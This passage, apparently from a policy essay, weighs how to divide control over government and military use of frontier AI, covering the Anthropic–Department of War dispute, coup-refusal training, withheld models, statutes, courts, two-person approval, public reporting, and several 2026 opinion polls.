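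Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This could work where the company cannot see how officials use its model. But the company would decide during training what counts as a coup, and a mistake could disable a model during a real emergency. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" might also let a secretary treat such training as a supply-chain risk. A statute that defined the forbidden acts and required independent tests would be a better basis for such training.

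**A company keeps its strongest model for itself.** Stratechery's *Myth and Mythos* doubts Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release, but finds the claim even more worrying if it is true. A developer may withhold a model out of caution or to gain an advantage, and the decision looks the same to outsiders either way. The right to refuse a sale lets a company withhold the model, but not hide its existence. A law could let the company delay release while requiring it to tell an independent body about the model. The body might also need power to limit some internal uses, because notification alone would not end a dangerous concentration of power.

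A government could give early access to AI models only to its political allies. It could let friendly companies and states repair their networks first, or give its own party's campaign a better model. Elections are a weak remedy if voters do not know about the favoritism, and the unfair advantage could affect the next election. Officials should publish how they choose partners and record their reasons for refusing anyone. Congress, the courts and states run by the opposition should get defensive tools at the same time as the executive. Giving allied countries access before hostile ones raises fewer concerns, because foreign countries do not compete in American elections.

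### Dividing control

No single body does well in all four cases, which is why many people both favour government oversight in general and opposed what the government did to Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen accused them of inconsistency, but the podcast host Rob Wiblin rejects the charge. A person can consistently want a law that binds every developer and also object when one official punishes one company over its contract.

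Legislation on permitted uses would protect against both a private veto and an official who stretches old laws to fit new technology. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep people in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported a committee's approval the next month, while Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, saw important gaps in the measures Congress was considering. In the autumn the Center for American Progress (2026), in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still asking for robust limits in the bill. But a statute takes months or years to pass,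 and adversaries would learn something about American plans from a detailed public list of permitted uses.

Independent courts protect against unlawful orders and retaliation, but they are slow and tend to trust the executive about war. In April, the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic's exclusion in place despite "novel and difficult questions", partly because the judges do not lightly override the Department of War on national security (order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). A court can examine secret evidence in private, but the public then cannot judge its reasoning.

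Using several suppliers protects a government against one company's refusal, failure or hidden loyalties. But the government has to pay to test and connect several models, and more people learn its secrets. Using several suppliers also adds little protection against the government's own officials if every supplier has accepted the same terms.

The most serious uses of AI could require approval from two people who do not answer to each other. These might include surveillance of a whole population, lethal autonomous weapons, and removing the safeguards from a very capable model. A 2016 British law requires both a minister and a judge to approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. In an emergency the minister can act first, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days. American nuclear launches are a poorer model because the president alone can order one. Two officers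 must act together to fire a missile, but their job is to carry out a valid order, not to judge whether it is wise. Shared approval is too slow for individual strikes in a battle, so it would have to cover a type of use in advance. It also means telling more people about secret plans.

Public reporting protects against favouritism and the secret stockpiling of AI capabilities. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on surveillance orders and targets without naming anyone. A similar report on AI could list how many models officials had delayed, how many organisations they had refused early access and how often they had approved each kind of grave use. Reporting would reveal some sensitive information, though a delay of several months would reduce the harm. It would also come too late to stop a fast abuse of power, so the country would need the courts and the second approver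 for that.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Several surveys asked about the limits companies set on AI while the Pentagon dispute was in the news. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that a technology think tank commissioned two days before Hegseth's deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and a poll published by Demand Progress (2026), a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, followed in March.

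| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults | Let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or require them to give the military full access | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it anyway |
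| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | 53% no |

The wording of the questions made a large difference to the answers. In the ITIF survey, 65 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees, but only 43 per cent favoured company limits when the alternative was full military access. When Change Research named the two sides, 78 per cent of Democrats chose Anthropic and 62 per cent of Republicans chose Hegseth. Its description may have helped Anthropic by saying that the company's rules were meant "to prevent misuse". Many respondents probably did not hold firm views, since 56 per cent of those in the ITIF survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

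None of these questions offered Congress as an option. Change Research found that voters who answered "something else" often asked for congressional oversight. Support for limits set by companies may therefore partly reflect distrust of the military's leaders rather than a wish for companies to govern. ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance* (2026), which reports a March survey of 2,200 adults, suggests that the limits are popular whoever sets them.

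By autumn the public had little confidence in either side. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

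*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters of both parties preferred that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, decide AI's future. This result is unsurprising if the question was worded that way. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

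Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey that let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 per cent and AI companies with 21 per cent. However, independent experts cannot stop a company or an official unless Congress gives them the power.
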